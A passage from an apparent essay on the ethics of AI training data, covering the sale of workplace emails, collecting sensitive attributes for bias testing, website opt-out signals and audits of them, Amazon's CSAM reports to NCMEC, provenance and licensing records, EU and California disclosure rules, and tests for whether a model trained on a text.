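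The union withdrew its objection in November after Google agreed to better terms, and a judge approved the sale on 17 November. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* that Google will not receive health data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, or identity documents. An independent assessor, chosen together with the union, must review the de-identified data, and Google has promised not to re-identify anyone. The head of a privacy company told Smalley that the data could still expose people if someone copied, licensed or breached it. EPIC's general counsel, quoted in its *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*, also doubts that anonymising can remove every privacy problem.

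Selling work emails sends them to strangers for a purpose employees could not have guessed, even if an employer can fairly say that the messages belong to the business and that staff knew managers might read them. A manager who reads an email to settle a complaint is still using it inside the company where it was written. Employees also had little choice about writing the emails, because few people can do an office job without email, and this makes them vulnerable in the contextual sense. The union helped because it could bargain for everyone at once, much like the steering board that Andrews and colleagues propose for datasets. It did not ask for a share of the money or try to stop the sale, although Spirit still owed the union's members holiday and sick pay.

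Most workers whose messages are put up for sale will have nobody to bargain for them. SimpleClosure, a firm that winds up failed startups, runs a marketplace where their founders can sell emails, code and archives from the workplace chat program Slack. Its chief executive says it has handled nearly 100 deals in a year and recovered over a million dollars for founders, according to Futurism's *Whale Fall*. That is about 10,000 dollars a deal. The firm is supposed to anonymise the data before a buyer gets it, but employees of a defunct startup have little chance of checking. Outsiders who wrote to these companies, such as job applicants, suppliers and employees' spouses, are even less likely to hear of a sale.

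### Testing for bias requires sensitive data

Although these cases all favour collecting less, a curator who records nothing sensitive cannot find out which people a model works badly for. Suppose a company tests a face detector on 10,000 people, 100 of whom have burn scars or another visible facial difference. The detector misses 30 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900. Its overall miss rate is only 1.3%, and unless someone has recorded who has a facial difference, nobody will notice that it misses 30% of those people.

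Andrews and colleagues point out that staying out of datasets does not protect people from such failures, because companies will use the software on them anyway. They add that the British privacy regulator allows organisations to collect sensitive attributes to check fairness. But of 28 computer vision datasets that researchers used to study fairness between 2014 and 2021, only eight had been designed with fairness in mind.

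Curators can get the labels by asking people or by having annotators guess from the pictures. They can then attach the labels to individual records or publish only totals.

| Approach | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | People know their own age, ancestry and disabilities | Needs contact with each person, and some will not want to answer |
| Inference by annotators | Works on scraped pictures | Produces guesses about people who never agreed to be labelled |
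| Aggregate reporting | Marks no individual as disabled or pregnant | Outsiders cannot calculate error rates for the group |

Annotators are often poor at inferring traits such as age from pictures. In one large dataset that Andrews and colleagues cite, annotators could not place 40.2% of the people in an age group. They are also less accurate about people from outside their own demographic group. Many curators discard pictures on which annotators disagree, which can remove people of mixed ancestry from a test that should include them. Inferring traits also doesn't protect people's privacy, because a file that marks a stranger as disabled may harm her whether the label is right or wrong.

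Self-report avoids such guesses. Andrews and colleagues propose asking where a person's ancestors came from, since official racial categories vary from country to country, and letting people answer in their own words if no option fits. The people most needed for a test may have the best reasons to decline. Many African Americans, for example, distrust medical research because of its history. A curator therefore has to explain what the data is for and who will see it before expecting an answer.

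Whether collecting data about attributes such as race or disability is worth the risk depends on what the model does. If a car's software fails to recognise people in wheelchairs, someone may die, so there is a strong reason to recruit wheelchair users and test it on them. The reason is much weaker for an app that sorts holiday pictures. If software is built to pick out Uyghurs, making it more accurate would only make the harm worse. Andrews and colleagues say their proposals are not meant for systems that detect or label such attributes.

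For disability and pregnancy, they advise publishing only totals, as Sony did in FHIBE. The totals show that disabled people took part, but a developer who downloads the dataset cannot tell whether a model fails on their images. The curator could solve this by keeping the individual labels on its own server, running the developer's model there and returning only the error rate for each group. This works for a group of several hundred, but in a group of three, one failure changes the error rate by 33 percentage points, and anyone who knows who the three are may be able to work out whose picture caused it.

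## Does failing to opt out count as consent?

Anthropic's 2025 notice included a switch that let users refuse to have their chats used for training, and the company could use the chats of anyone who didn't change it. Many curators of web data also treat silence as permission. They rarely ask first, but they leave out sites that have objected and treat the rest as available. Ruth's posts about her brother's drinking are therefore open to training unless somebody objects, and most ways of objecting are available only to whoever runs the website.

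### How a website tells crawlers to stay away

The commonest opt-out signal is a line in robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on a website. Site owners have used such files since 1994, originally to stop crawlers from overloading their servers. The owner of Ruth's forum could write:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/
```

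GPTBot collects training data for OpenAI, and CCBot is Common Crawl's crawler. The slash covers every page, so in the first four lines the forum asks both crawlers to stay away from the whole site. The asterisk stands for all other crawlers, which may visit everything except the members' directory. Nothing in the file stops a crawler that ignores it. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) points out that an owner cannot name a crawler they have never heard of, and so must choose between admitting it and turning away all crawlers. Turning them all away would also cut the forum off from search engines.

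Newer signals specify how content may be used instead of which crawler may collect it. The TDM (text and data mining) Reservation Protocol lets a site opt its content out of mining with a separate file, a tag in the page or a header that the server sends with the page. Content Signals, which the network company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, add a line to robots.txt such as "search=yes, ai-train=no". The company Spawning devised ai.txt, which a developer's software is meant to check whenever it downloads a picture, so that it catches objections made after a curator compiled the list of links. Spawning also launched a website, Have I Been Trained?, where people could search LAION-5B for their pictures and ask developers to leave them out.

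| Method | What it can refuse | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Visits by named crawlers to all or part of a site | The site owner, if the host allows it |
| TDM Reservation Protocol | Text and data mining | The site owner, ideally on the copyright owner's instructions |
| Content Signals | Particular uses, such as training but not search | The site owner, or the platform that writes robots.txt |
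| ai.txt | Training on media files | The site owner |
| Dataset search and removal | One picture or record in a published dataset | Anyone who knows of the dataset and can find the record |

Owen can use only the last of these. Before using it, he would have to learn that his sister had written about him and that a curator had copied the forum, then find the post in a dataset that its owner may never have published.

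European copyright law gives these signals some legal force. Since 2019, it has let anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the copyright owner has reserved that use, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect such reservations. Courts have not settled what counts as a valid reservation. In 2024, a court in Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers, while one in Budapest accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection. The privacy regulators' draft guidelines on scraping also advise companies to avoid sites whose operators clearly object to it.

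The copyright rule is an exception to the owner's rights, so it permits copying without consent. A developer who relies on it cannot claim that the owner agreed to the copying. The rule also gives Owen no power to object, because he owns no copyright in Ruth's post.

### Artists who wanted to refuse and could not

Even people with their own websites often cannot use robots.txt. Liu, Luo and colleagues (*Somesite I Used To Crawl*, 2024) surveyed 203 artists, most of them professionals, and found that 59% had never heard of it. After reading a short explanation, 75% of these artists said they would probably use it to refuse AI crawlers. Of 38 artists who had a website and already knew about robots.txt, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how.

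The team then examined 1,182 artists' websites. Most ran on one of eight hosting services. Only one service, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit robots.txt freely, and none of its customers in the sample had done so. Squarespace offered a single button for refusing AI crawlers, and 49 of its 293 artists (17%) had pressed it. Comparing this 17% with the 75% of surveyed artists who liked the idea probably overstates the effect of ignorance. The two figures describe different artists, and the survey spread through artists' networks where many members already used tools against AI. But the button did not mention robots.txt or list the crawlers it covered, so some owners may not have understood what it offered.

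### The first large audit of opt-outs

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large audit of opt-outs in training data, *Consent in Crisis*. They studied 14,000 websites whose text appears in C4, RefinedWeb or Dolma, three open collections built from Common Crawl. About 4,000 were the largest sources of text, and they drew the other 10,000 at random. They used archived copies to track each site's robots.txt and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024.

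In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in these collections came from sites that completely barred at least one major AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024, the share had risen to 5% to 7%, and to 20% to 33% among the largest sources. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google announced the names that sites could use to refuse them. Some owners had probably objected already but lacked a practical way to say so, so their earlier silence did not mean they agreed.

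Sites also refused some companies much more often than others. Among C4's largest sources, they barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of the text, Anthropic's from 13.3% and Meta's from 4.1%. This is probably because more owners had heard of ChatGPT. Few are likely to have compared the three companies and decided to trust Meta.

By contrast, between 45% and 55% of the text came from sites whose terms of service restricted how others could use it. Many of these terms were general bans on crawling or commercial use that lawyers may have written without AI in mind, so they do not show that the owners of half the web oppose training. Still, a site owner who put nothing in robots.txt may have refused in the terms of service, which crawlers generally do not read. Longpre and colleagues did not claim that a missing restriction implies consent.

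Restrictions had been forecast to keep rising, but Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular sites dropped their explicit restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI. For such a publisher, an opt-out can be a bargaining position, and lifting it shows that the publisher is satisfied with the price but doesn't show what the people in its articles want.

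### Who sets the opt-outs in five countries

An opt-out does not always express the site owner's wishes either. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) checked 3,445,751 reachable sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. It compared their robots.txt files with the templates that hosting companies and shop platforms write for their customers, and looked for identical files on different sites. This separated opt-outs that a company had set by default from those that an owner had switched on, copied or written.

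Only 45,837 of the sites, or 1.3%, opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Most of the difference comes from Shoptet, a platform that hosts online shops. Its default settings allow search and refuse training unless the shop owner changes them, so the difference doesn't show that Czechs object to AI training five times as often as Germans do.

Platform and hosting defaults account for 78% of the Czech opt-outs. About 38 in every 1,000 Czech sites opt out, but a company made the choice in advance for about 30 of them. That leaves about 8 in 1,000, or 0.84%. The German rate is 0.70%, or just under 0.6% without Germany's own defaults. Excluding defaults therefore removes most of the gap between the two countries. Defaults set 71% of the opt-outs in Slovakia, where Shoptet is also popular, and between 15% and 20% in the other three countries.

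Lawenda calls this delegated consent, a consent signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users. Between 60% and 67% of Shoptet's shops in its three main markets carry the opt-out, as do 95% of the shops on IdoSell, a Polish platform with a similar default. Where owners have to switch on the opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% of the sites at any company have one.

The remaining 0.84% is also an upper limit on deliberate choices by Czech owners, because it includes files that owners copied from elsewhere and files that software generated. But some shop owners may have seen Shoptet's default and been glad to keep it. Lawenda studied files and interviewed no one, so he cannot say how many. He also could not see sites that block crawlers at the network level without announcing it in a file.

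### Why Common Crawl hides refusals

Lawenda took his lists of sites from Common Crawl, as other researchers often do, and this makes refusal look rarer than it is. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that bars its crawler rarely enters the archive, and a researcher who uses the archive as a list of websites will probably never check that site.

Slovakia's domain registry publishes all its registered names, so Lawenda could check the Common Crawl list against a random sample. He drew 10,000 names, reached 7,787 working sites, and found that 4.30% of them opted out. Among the sites also on the Common Crawl list, the rate was 2.94%, so the list understated the opt-out rate by about a third.

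Sites that barred Common Crawl's crawler made up 2.75% of those missing from the list and only 0.35% of those on it. Opt-outs that did not name this crawler were about equally common in both groups. Platform defaults set only 30% of the opt-outs in the registry sample, against 71% on the Slovak list. Owners who set their own opt-outs often bar Common Crawl and so are left out of the count. The other four countries' opt-out rates are probably too low for the same reason, but only Slovakia's registry allows a check. Even by the corrected figure, more than 95% of Slovak sites have not opted out.

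### Do crawlers obey?

Most training crawlers run by large companies obeyed robots.txt when Liu and colleagues tested them. The team set up two websites that refused AI crawlers and monitored visits for six months from September 2024. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted, and seven complied, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl. ByteDance's crawler read the file but took the pages anyway. Two test sites cannot show how a company treats valuable sites. Still, the results are better than the surveyed artists expected, since 77% of those new to robots.txt doubted that AI companies would respect it.

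Compliance is much worse among page fetchers, which load a page when someone asks a chatbot about it. Of 23 fetchers from smaller companies, Liu and colleagues found only one that read and respected robots.txt. In the first half of 2026, about 15% of the fetchers identified on European sites reached pages that the sites had disallowed, according to PPC Land (2026). The figure comes from TollBit, which sells tools for charging bots for access and has an interest in showing that they break sites' rules. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to its fetcher because a user requested the page, while Anthropic says that its fetcher follows robots.txt.

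A fetcher does not collect training data directly. But if a stranger asks a chatbot to summarise Ruth's post, the text can become part of a conversation, and many companies train on conversations by default. Her post can then end up in training data even though the training crawler complied with the forum's refusal.

An opt-out can also miss developers who download pictures through a shared dataset. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied a sample of CommonPool, a dataset whose users download each picture from its original address. They could check the robots.txt files for about 1.13 million image-text pairs. Nearly half came from servers that barred GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, from everything, but fewer than 2% came from servers that barred all crawlers. CommonPool's download software does not identify itself as GPTBot, so a developer can use it to collect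 training pictures from a server that has refused OpenAI and still comply with the robots.txt file.

Many of the servers had also barred Common Crawl, although CommonPool came from its archive. Lee and colleagues suspect that the owners changed their minds after Common Crawl had visited. Alternatively, Common Crawl may have visited the web page while the picture was on another company's server, whose robots.txt it did not need to check. In either case, the dataset still directs downloaders to servers whose owners have barred crawlers.

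Owners who distrust robots.txt can block crawlers outright. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, announced that from 15 September 2026 it would block training crawlers and page fetchers by default on newly added sites, on pages with advertisements. The block works on crawlers that identify themselves accurately, and the default is another decision a company makes for its customers.

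### A standard that records silence as "unknown"

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has been trying to agree on one vocabulary for these preferences, but progress has been poor. According to the IETF's unofficial *Session Summary* (2025), the working group was "back to square one" in November 2025 after it failed to agree on a draft. Minutes from the IETF (2026) show that by March the group had removed many of the disputed terms, but that little happened between meetings.

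*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) treats silence as neither consent nor refusal. It lets a site allow or disallow each of two uses, AI model training and search. If the site does neither, software records the preference as "unknown", and the draft does not specify what a developer should do then. It also leaves developers free to ignore a refusal. The draft, dated 19 August 2026, still carries a warning that it does not reflect the group's consensus.

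### When silence shows agreement

Silence can sometimes express consent. In the 1970s, the philosopher A. John Simmons wrote about whether citizens tacitly consent to their governments. He described a company chairman who announces a new meeting time and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody speaks, the chairman can fairly say that the board agreed, because everyone heard the question, objecting would have taken a few seconds, and an objection would have counted.

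Web opt-outs seldom meet these conditions. Most of the surveyed artists had never heard of robots.txt, though they had more reason than most people to know about it. Ruth may not know that the forum has such a file, and Owen does not know the post exists. Large sites with technical staff are most like the members of the board. Lawenda found that sites on a list of the most popular websites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites, and that 31% of German sites in the top 10,000 opted out. He warns that the gap between popular and other sites may reflect different wishes as well as different resources, since a small shop may want chatbots to recommend it.

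Objecting can also hurt whoever objects. A Rutgers and Wharton study cited by PPC Land found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. A publisher that stays silent to keep its readers has made a choice under pressure, and its silence does not show that it would agree to training if it could refuse without losing them. To refuse, Ruth would have to stop posting and lose the advice she came for. She could ask the forum's owner to add a line to robots.txt, but the owner doesn't have to agree. The large training crawlers mostly follow robots.txt, but people who already hold a copy of the posts may never check it.

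If silence meant agreement, Lawenda's data would imply that about 98% of the owners who must switch an opt-out on agree to training, but only about 5% of shop owners on IdoSell do. Two groups of ordinary businesses are unlikely to differ so much. Shoptet is an even clearer case. It changed its template, and archived files show that its opt-out line appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between early August and mid-September 2026. If silence were consent, thousands of Czech shopkeepers would have withdrawn their consent within those few weeks without doing anything.

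A default opt-out is weak evidence that a shop owner objects, just as a missing one is weak evidence that the owner agrees. Liu and colleagues did, however, find 79 popular sites whose robots.txt explicitly allowed GPTBot. A curator can cite a line like that to show that the site agreed, but it doesn't show that anyone else did.

### Is there any other scheme that works at web scale?

Defenders of opt-outs can accept all this and reply that nothing else is feasible, since curators cannot ask everyone. Curators can use software to read three million robots.txt files in a few days, at almost no cost, and honor every refusal they find. If they could use only sites whose owners had given permission, they would probably lose nearly everything, because owners who rarely opt out would rarely opt in either. Most of the lost material would be harmless, and many of its owners would not have minded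 its use.

This is a good reason for curators to honour opt-outs and for platforms to make them easier. Failing to opt out is still not consent, so curators have to justify using the data in some other way. Robots.txt doesn't help with that, because a page of bicycle repair tips and a forum about addiction may have identical files.

Lee and colleagues want curators to move to opt-in consent, partly because many people do not know that scraping happens and so cannot object to it. Opt-in is the better rule for sensitive data, because wrongly including Ruth's forum may expose Owen, while leaving it out does the curator almost no harm. For ordinary shop pages, a mistake does little harm either way, so it is reasonable to use them until somebody objects.

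### Should robots.txt have the force of law?

Lawmakers could enforce opt-outs by penalising anyone whose crawler ignores robots.txt. That would help the artists whom Liu and colleagues surveyed, but it would also favour large companies, as a strict consent rule might. OpenAI and Google copied much of the web before most sites objected, while a newcomer would be limited to sites that still allow crawling. Longpre and colleagues warn that restrictions already affect academic research and non-commercial projects. Among C4's largest sources, sites had barred the Internet Archive from 3.2% of the text. Strict enforcement would make it harder to preserve public pages and to audit what companies do with them.

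It could also override the people who wrote the material. Suppose Ruth wanted her advice to other families to reach as many people as possible, including chatbot users. The forum's owner could still bar every crawler. Under the IETF draft, if Ruth attached a permission to her post and the forum attached a refusal, the refusal would prevail, because the most restrictive preference applies unless a contract provides otherwise. The law would then protect the forum's control over Ruth's words, supposedly on her behalf.

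These are serious objections to making robots.txt binding on everyone for every purpose. Exceptions for archives, researchers and auditors, along with signals that individual authors can set, would partly answer them. But the objections are a much weaker justification for a developer who wants to ignore a refusal today. The developer usually cannot tell whether the refusal came from the site's owner, its platform or an author who asked for it, and has no evidence that Ruth would have said yes. In Owen's case, a refusal that the platform set without consulting anyone still keeps his relapse out of the dataset.

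## How can anyone find out where training data came from?

A curator can leave out a site that has refused consent only if they know which records came from it. They need the data's provenance, a record of where it came from, under what terms, and what people have done to it since. Amazon can afford better records than almost anyone, but in 2025 it reported more than a million suspected abuse images in its training data and told child protection officials almost nothing about where they came from.

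### Amazon's million reports

American internet companies that find suspected CSAM must report it to the CyberTipline, which the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) operates. Before training its models, Amazon scanned billions of publicly available files. Its software compared the files' hashes with those of known abuse images, much as Thiel's team had done with LAION-5B, and Amazon removed and reported every match. Amazon counts 1,098,047 matches in its transparency report for 2025.

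Software that compares perceptual hashes accepts a match if two hashes are similar enough, and Amazon deliberately set a loose threshold for similarity. A loose threshold catches child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that someone has cropped or recoloured, but it also catches unrelated pictures. When people later reviewed Amazon's matches, they confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and found that the other 99.60% were false positives, which Amazon then retracted.

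The loose threshold made sense for cleaning a training set, because losing a million harmless files out of billions makes little difference to a developer. It was a bad choice for reporting crimes, because it flagged about 250 false cases for every real one.

NCMEC told the US Senate that police could act on none of the reports, even those about real cases, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). A hash match identifies a picture, but investigators also need to know where it was online to look for whoever uploaded it and ask the host to delete it. Amazon had removed the pictures from its own copy of the data, but the originals may have stayed online.

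An Amazon spokesperson said that the company did not have these details "because of how this data is sourced", according to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Bloomberg's investigation as carried by The Star. But NCMEC told the Senate that an Amazon representative had said the systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain" such information. Some of this information was recoverable. In an April 2026 letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon (2026) wrote that it had identified web addresses for the confirmed images "where available" and passed them to NCMEC. By August, the company was having people check matches before it reported them, and its reports included the source address and the file, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

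Companies other than Amazon had already sent NCMEC AI-related reports with details that police could use, an NCMEC official told Bloomberg. In 2025, NCMEC received more than 12,000 reports about CSAM in training data, not counting Amazon's, according to its *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

### How one checkbox misled the press

The form for NCMEC's CyberTipline had a single box labelled "Generative AI". Companies ticked it when a user made an abuse image with AI, when a user typed a request for one, and when a scan found a real abuse photograph in training data. In July 2025, the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet.

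After Bloomberg's investigation, Pfefferkorn (2026) pointed out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that about 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon and that none of these concerned AI-generated material. At least 78% of the reports behind the headline were therefore unrelated to its subject. By then, a press release for a Senate bill had repeated the error. The newspaper had published a correction after a day, but Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* notes that the correction mentioned only attempts to create material and left out the scanning of training data.

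Pfefferkorn's letter at first described all 380,000 as known abuse images. An update the next day added that many were probably false positives, and Amazon's later review suggests that nearly all of them were. The number had been read first as a count of synthetic abuse images and then as a count of real ones, and both readings were wrong. A few more fields on the form, for where the company had found the file and whether anyone had looked at it, would have prevented both mistakes.

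### What a provenance record has to hold

A useful record shows where each item came from, when and on what terms it was obtained, whether the people in it agreed, what anyone has changed since, and which earlier datasets it passed through. Samir, the volunteer with a stammer, is an easy case because the laboratory that recorded him knows all of this. Suppose a university later merges the laboratory's recordings with eleven other speech collections, and a company then merges the result with podcasts and audiobooks.

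| Field | Laboratory's record | After the university's merge | After the company's merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Participant 0412, recorded in the laboratory | "Clinical speech" | "Public speech data" |
| Date | 14 March 2025 | 2025 | 2026, the year of the merge |
| Terms | Speech recognition only; no voice cloning or screening of job applicants | "Research use" | "Apache-2.0", a licence that permits almost any use |
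| Consent | Signed form; may withdraw | "Yes" | Blank |
| Changes | Background noise removed | Volume adjusted, files renumbered | Cut into ten-second clips |
| Earlier datasets | None | A list of all twelve collections | The university's collection |

All of this can happen without anyone being dishonest. The university had to fit twelve sets of terms into one column, so it wrote a short entry that seemed to cover them all. It lists the twelve collections but renumbered the files, so nobody can tell which recordings came from which collection. The company needed a licence for its web page and chose a common one.

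If Samir withdraws, the laboratory can ask the university to delete participant 0412, but the university no longer has a file with that number. The company has never heard of the laboratory. A start-up that wants to clone voices will find Samir's clips under a permissive licence and see no reason to leave them out.

Both curators could easily have prevented the most important losses by keeping the label "0412", the laboratory's name and a link to the original terms with every clip. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) recommends that anyone who merges datasets disclose the full chain of sources. It also asks curators to state the licence, even if the answer is "unclear", because users can't tell from a missing licence whether they may use the data at all. The audit behind these recommendations found two datasets whose published summaries and methods sections disagreed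 about where the data came from, so curators can lose track even of their own work.

For Ruth's forum post, a curator could record the page's address, the crawl date, and the contents of the forum's robots.txt file that day. The truthful entry under consent would be that nobody asked Ruth or Owen.

### Datasheets, nutrition labels and machine-readable metadata

Curators have three common ways to document a dataset. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, in which the curator answers a long list of questions in prose. They modelled these on the sheets that come with electronic components. The same year, Sarah Holland and colleagues proposed the dataset nutrition label, a short standard panel like the one on a cereal box. Software can fill in part of the label by analysing the data. Croissant, a format that an industry and academic group released in 2024, puts the description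 into a structured file that search engines and training software can read.

| Format | What it records best | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Reasons, doubts and known problems, in the curator's own words | Sometimes peer reviewers; otherwise nobody |
| Nutrition label | Key facts and statistics at a glance | Software can recompute the statistics; the rest depends on the curator |
| Machine-readable metadata | Licence, files, fields and sources, in a fixed form | Software checks that the entries are present and well formed |

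Of these formats, the datasheet is the best for disclosing a dataset's shortcomings. Gadre and colleagues could explain in CommonPool's datasheet that they had not notified the people whose data they collected, which would not fit in a form that only has a field for the licence. But a program that assembles a training set from many sources cannot rely on written explanations, so anything that should stop it from using a source has to be in the metadata as well.

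*CroissantMiner* (2026) describes a way to extract and validate the metadata automatically, which makes it easier to produce. However, software can only extract what somebody wrote down, and a well-formed entry can still be false. If the company in Samir's case published a Croissant file that gave the licence as Apache-2.0, an automatic format check would pass it.

All three formats also mostly describe a dataset as a whole, which is enough if every record has the same history, as in FHIBE. Once curators merge datasets, each record needs its own entry, or at least a pointer to the dataset it came from.

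### How often curators get the licence right

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers that Longpre helps to lead, published the best-known audit of this kind in 2024. Its members, who included lawyers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets used to refine language models back to the creators' own papers or web pages. They then compared the licences they found there with those listed on popular hosting sites. The sites listed no licence for more than 70% of the datasets. When they did list one, it was wrong more than half the time, often because it was more permissive than the creators intended.

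Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 let people reuse a work for nearly any purpose as long as they pass on the licence text and the required notices. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced data from Hugging Face, where curators publish datasets and developers publish models, to applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of 1,015 datasets labelled as permissive, 96.5% lacked the licence text, and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among the applications, 74.2% had both.

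Jewitt and colleagues argue that without the licence text, reuse may fall outside the licence, leaving users with no permission at all. That is possible, but someone who labels a dataset "MIT" almost certainly means to let others use it, and a court might well agree. The loss of notices between datasets, models and applications is more serious for provenance. Even when a dataset had complete licensing documents, only 27.59% of the models trained on it kept the notice, and only 5.75% of applications kept the notice of a model that had one.

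Most models cannot be traced to a training dataset. Jewitt and colleagues started with about 152,000 models that had attracted some interest or were ancestors of models that had. They could identify a training dataset for only 39,942 of them, about a quarter. Developers had given 12,514 dataset names, and the team could not match nearly a fifth of these to anything on Hugging Face.

Other recent studies have also found poor documentation. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined automatically generated lists of the components in Hugging Face models and found information about datasets in 39.35% of them. *VIDS* (2026) scored four well-known collections of medical images against its own standard, which none of them was designed to meet, and they averaged 8% for provenance. The standard asks for details such as who labelled each scan, when, and with what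 tool, which a hospital might reasonably want to know before relying on a model for a diagnosis.

Even if every dataset in Jewitt and colleagues' sample had perfect paperwork, it would still be unclear whether anyone had asked the people in the data for their consent.

### What the EU and California make developers disclose

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which covers public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data, as well as how the developer respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market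 before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Developers may keep the answers broad. They report the amount of text by ticking one of three bands, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. For scraped data, they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken, and small companies list fewer. A large newspaper will probably be on the list, but Ruth's forum, which a few dozen people read, will not. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that developers may describe some datasets only "in a general manner". According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission will not audit the content itself, though it can act on complaints.

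Compliance was poor at first. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for public summaries of training content and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four from smaller developers, and a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that resembled the template. They graded all five on 242 points. The Swiss model Apertus did best, with 92.9% for transparency, and Phi-4 did worst, with 33.3%. Microsoft answered one of the template's questions about data sources by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

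The large companies have since published more. On the day enforcement began, Blankvoort and Pandit's group had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 as still missing (AI Accountability Lab, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The researchers had come across the summaries from Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident, on dedicated pages. The group has now found 80 summaries, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026) page reports that the AI Office is investigating whether companies comply. Maynard, who collects the summaries on a personal website, found that no official register exists.

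High grades offer limited reassurance, because Blankvoort and colleagues assessed whether a summary was complete, clear and easy to find but could not compare it with the data itself. Owen would learn only that the developer had scraped websites, even from a complete and truthful summary. That would help him decide whether to write to the company, but he would still have to ask about his sister's post, which would identify him.

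California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites, including the sources or owners of the datasets, when the data was collected, whether it was bought or licensed, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. Whether it contains personal information seems to matter most to the people the data describes, but the law takes its definition of that term from the state's privacy act, which excludes publicly available information. So a developer could train on many scraped pages about identifiable people and truthfully answer that some or all of them contain no personal information.

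### What outsiders can test for themselves

Someone who does not trust a summary of the training data can test the model. The most convincing evidence that a text was used is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word, as with the Harry Potter novel. This test works mainly for famous texts, and a model may have been trained on a text that it fails to reproduce.

Membership inference, a subtler test, measures how well a language model predicts a given text. The model assigns a probability to each word that might come next, and anyone who can see those probabilities can calculate the usual measure, the loss. This is the average of −log *p* over all the words in the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the loss on Ruth's post is unusually low, the model may have been trained on it.

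It may also be low because the post is easy to predict, and this is the main weakness of the method. Michael Duan and colleagues tested five versions of it in 2024 on models whose training data is public, so they could check the answers. In most cases the tests did barely better than random guessing. Some earlier studies had reported much better results, but many of them had compared old web pages from the training data with newer pages that weren't in it. Debeshee Das and colleagues showed that a program could tell such groups apart by their dates and wording, without using the model.

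Planted text is more reliable because the tester controls the comparison. Suppose the owner of a recipe site writes 1,000 versions of a nonsense sentence, picks one at random to hide on the site, and keeps the other 999 secret. A model that never trained on the site or a copy of it has only a one in 1,000 chance of predicting the hidden version better than all the others. If a model does predict that version best, the owner has good evidence that the model trained on the page or a copy of it.

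This works only if the model has memorised the sentence. In 2024, Matthieu Meeus and colleagues planted made-up passages in the training text of a fairly small language model. They could not detect medium-length passages repeated 100 times. With longer passages repeated 1,000 times, the test could tell a planted passage from an unused one about three times out of four. Larger models memorise more, but developers routinely delete repeated text before training, which would remove many of the planted passages. The owner must also plant the text before the crawler arrives, so the method cannot help with anything already scraped. Most commercial chatbots do not reveal the probabilities that the test needs.

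Testing is easier when the suspect dataset is public. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *DIPBox*, compared eight collections of brain scans from Hugging Face and found many identical images under different licences. They write that one collection, whose licence forbids commercial use and altered versions, seems to have been repackaged into four others. But they also found that its uploader had posted it later than the rest, so it may be the copy. Identical images show that copying occurred, but identifying who copied requires a dated record.

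Dong and colleagues' own tool also looks for disguised copies, such as blurred pictures or new ones an image generator made from the originals. In tests on 320 altered datasets and 590 models, it caught considerably more copying than earlier methods. It compares a suspect model or dataset with the original collection, so a hospital that owns thousands of scans can use it, but a patient whose scan is among them cannot, and neither can Anna or Owen.

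### Developers who cannot tell what they may use

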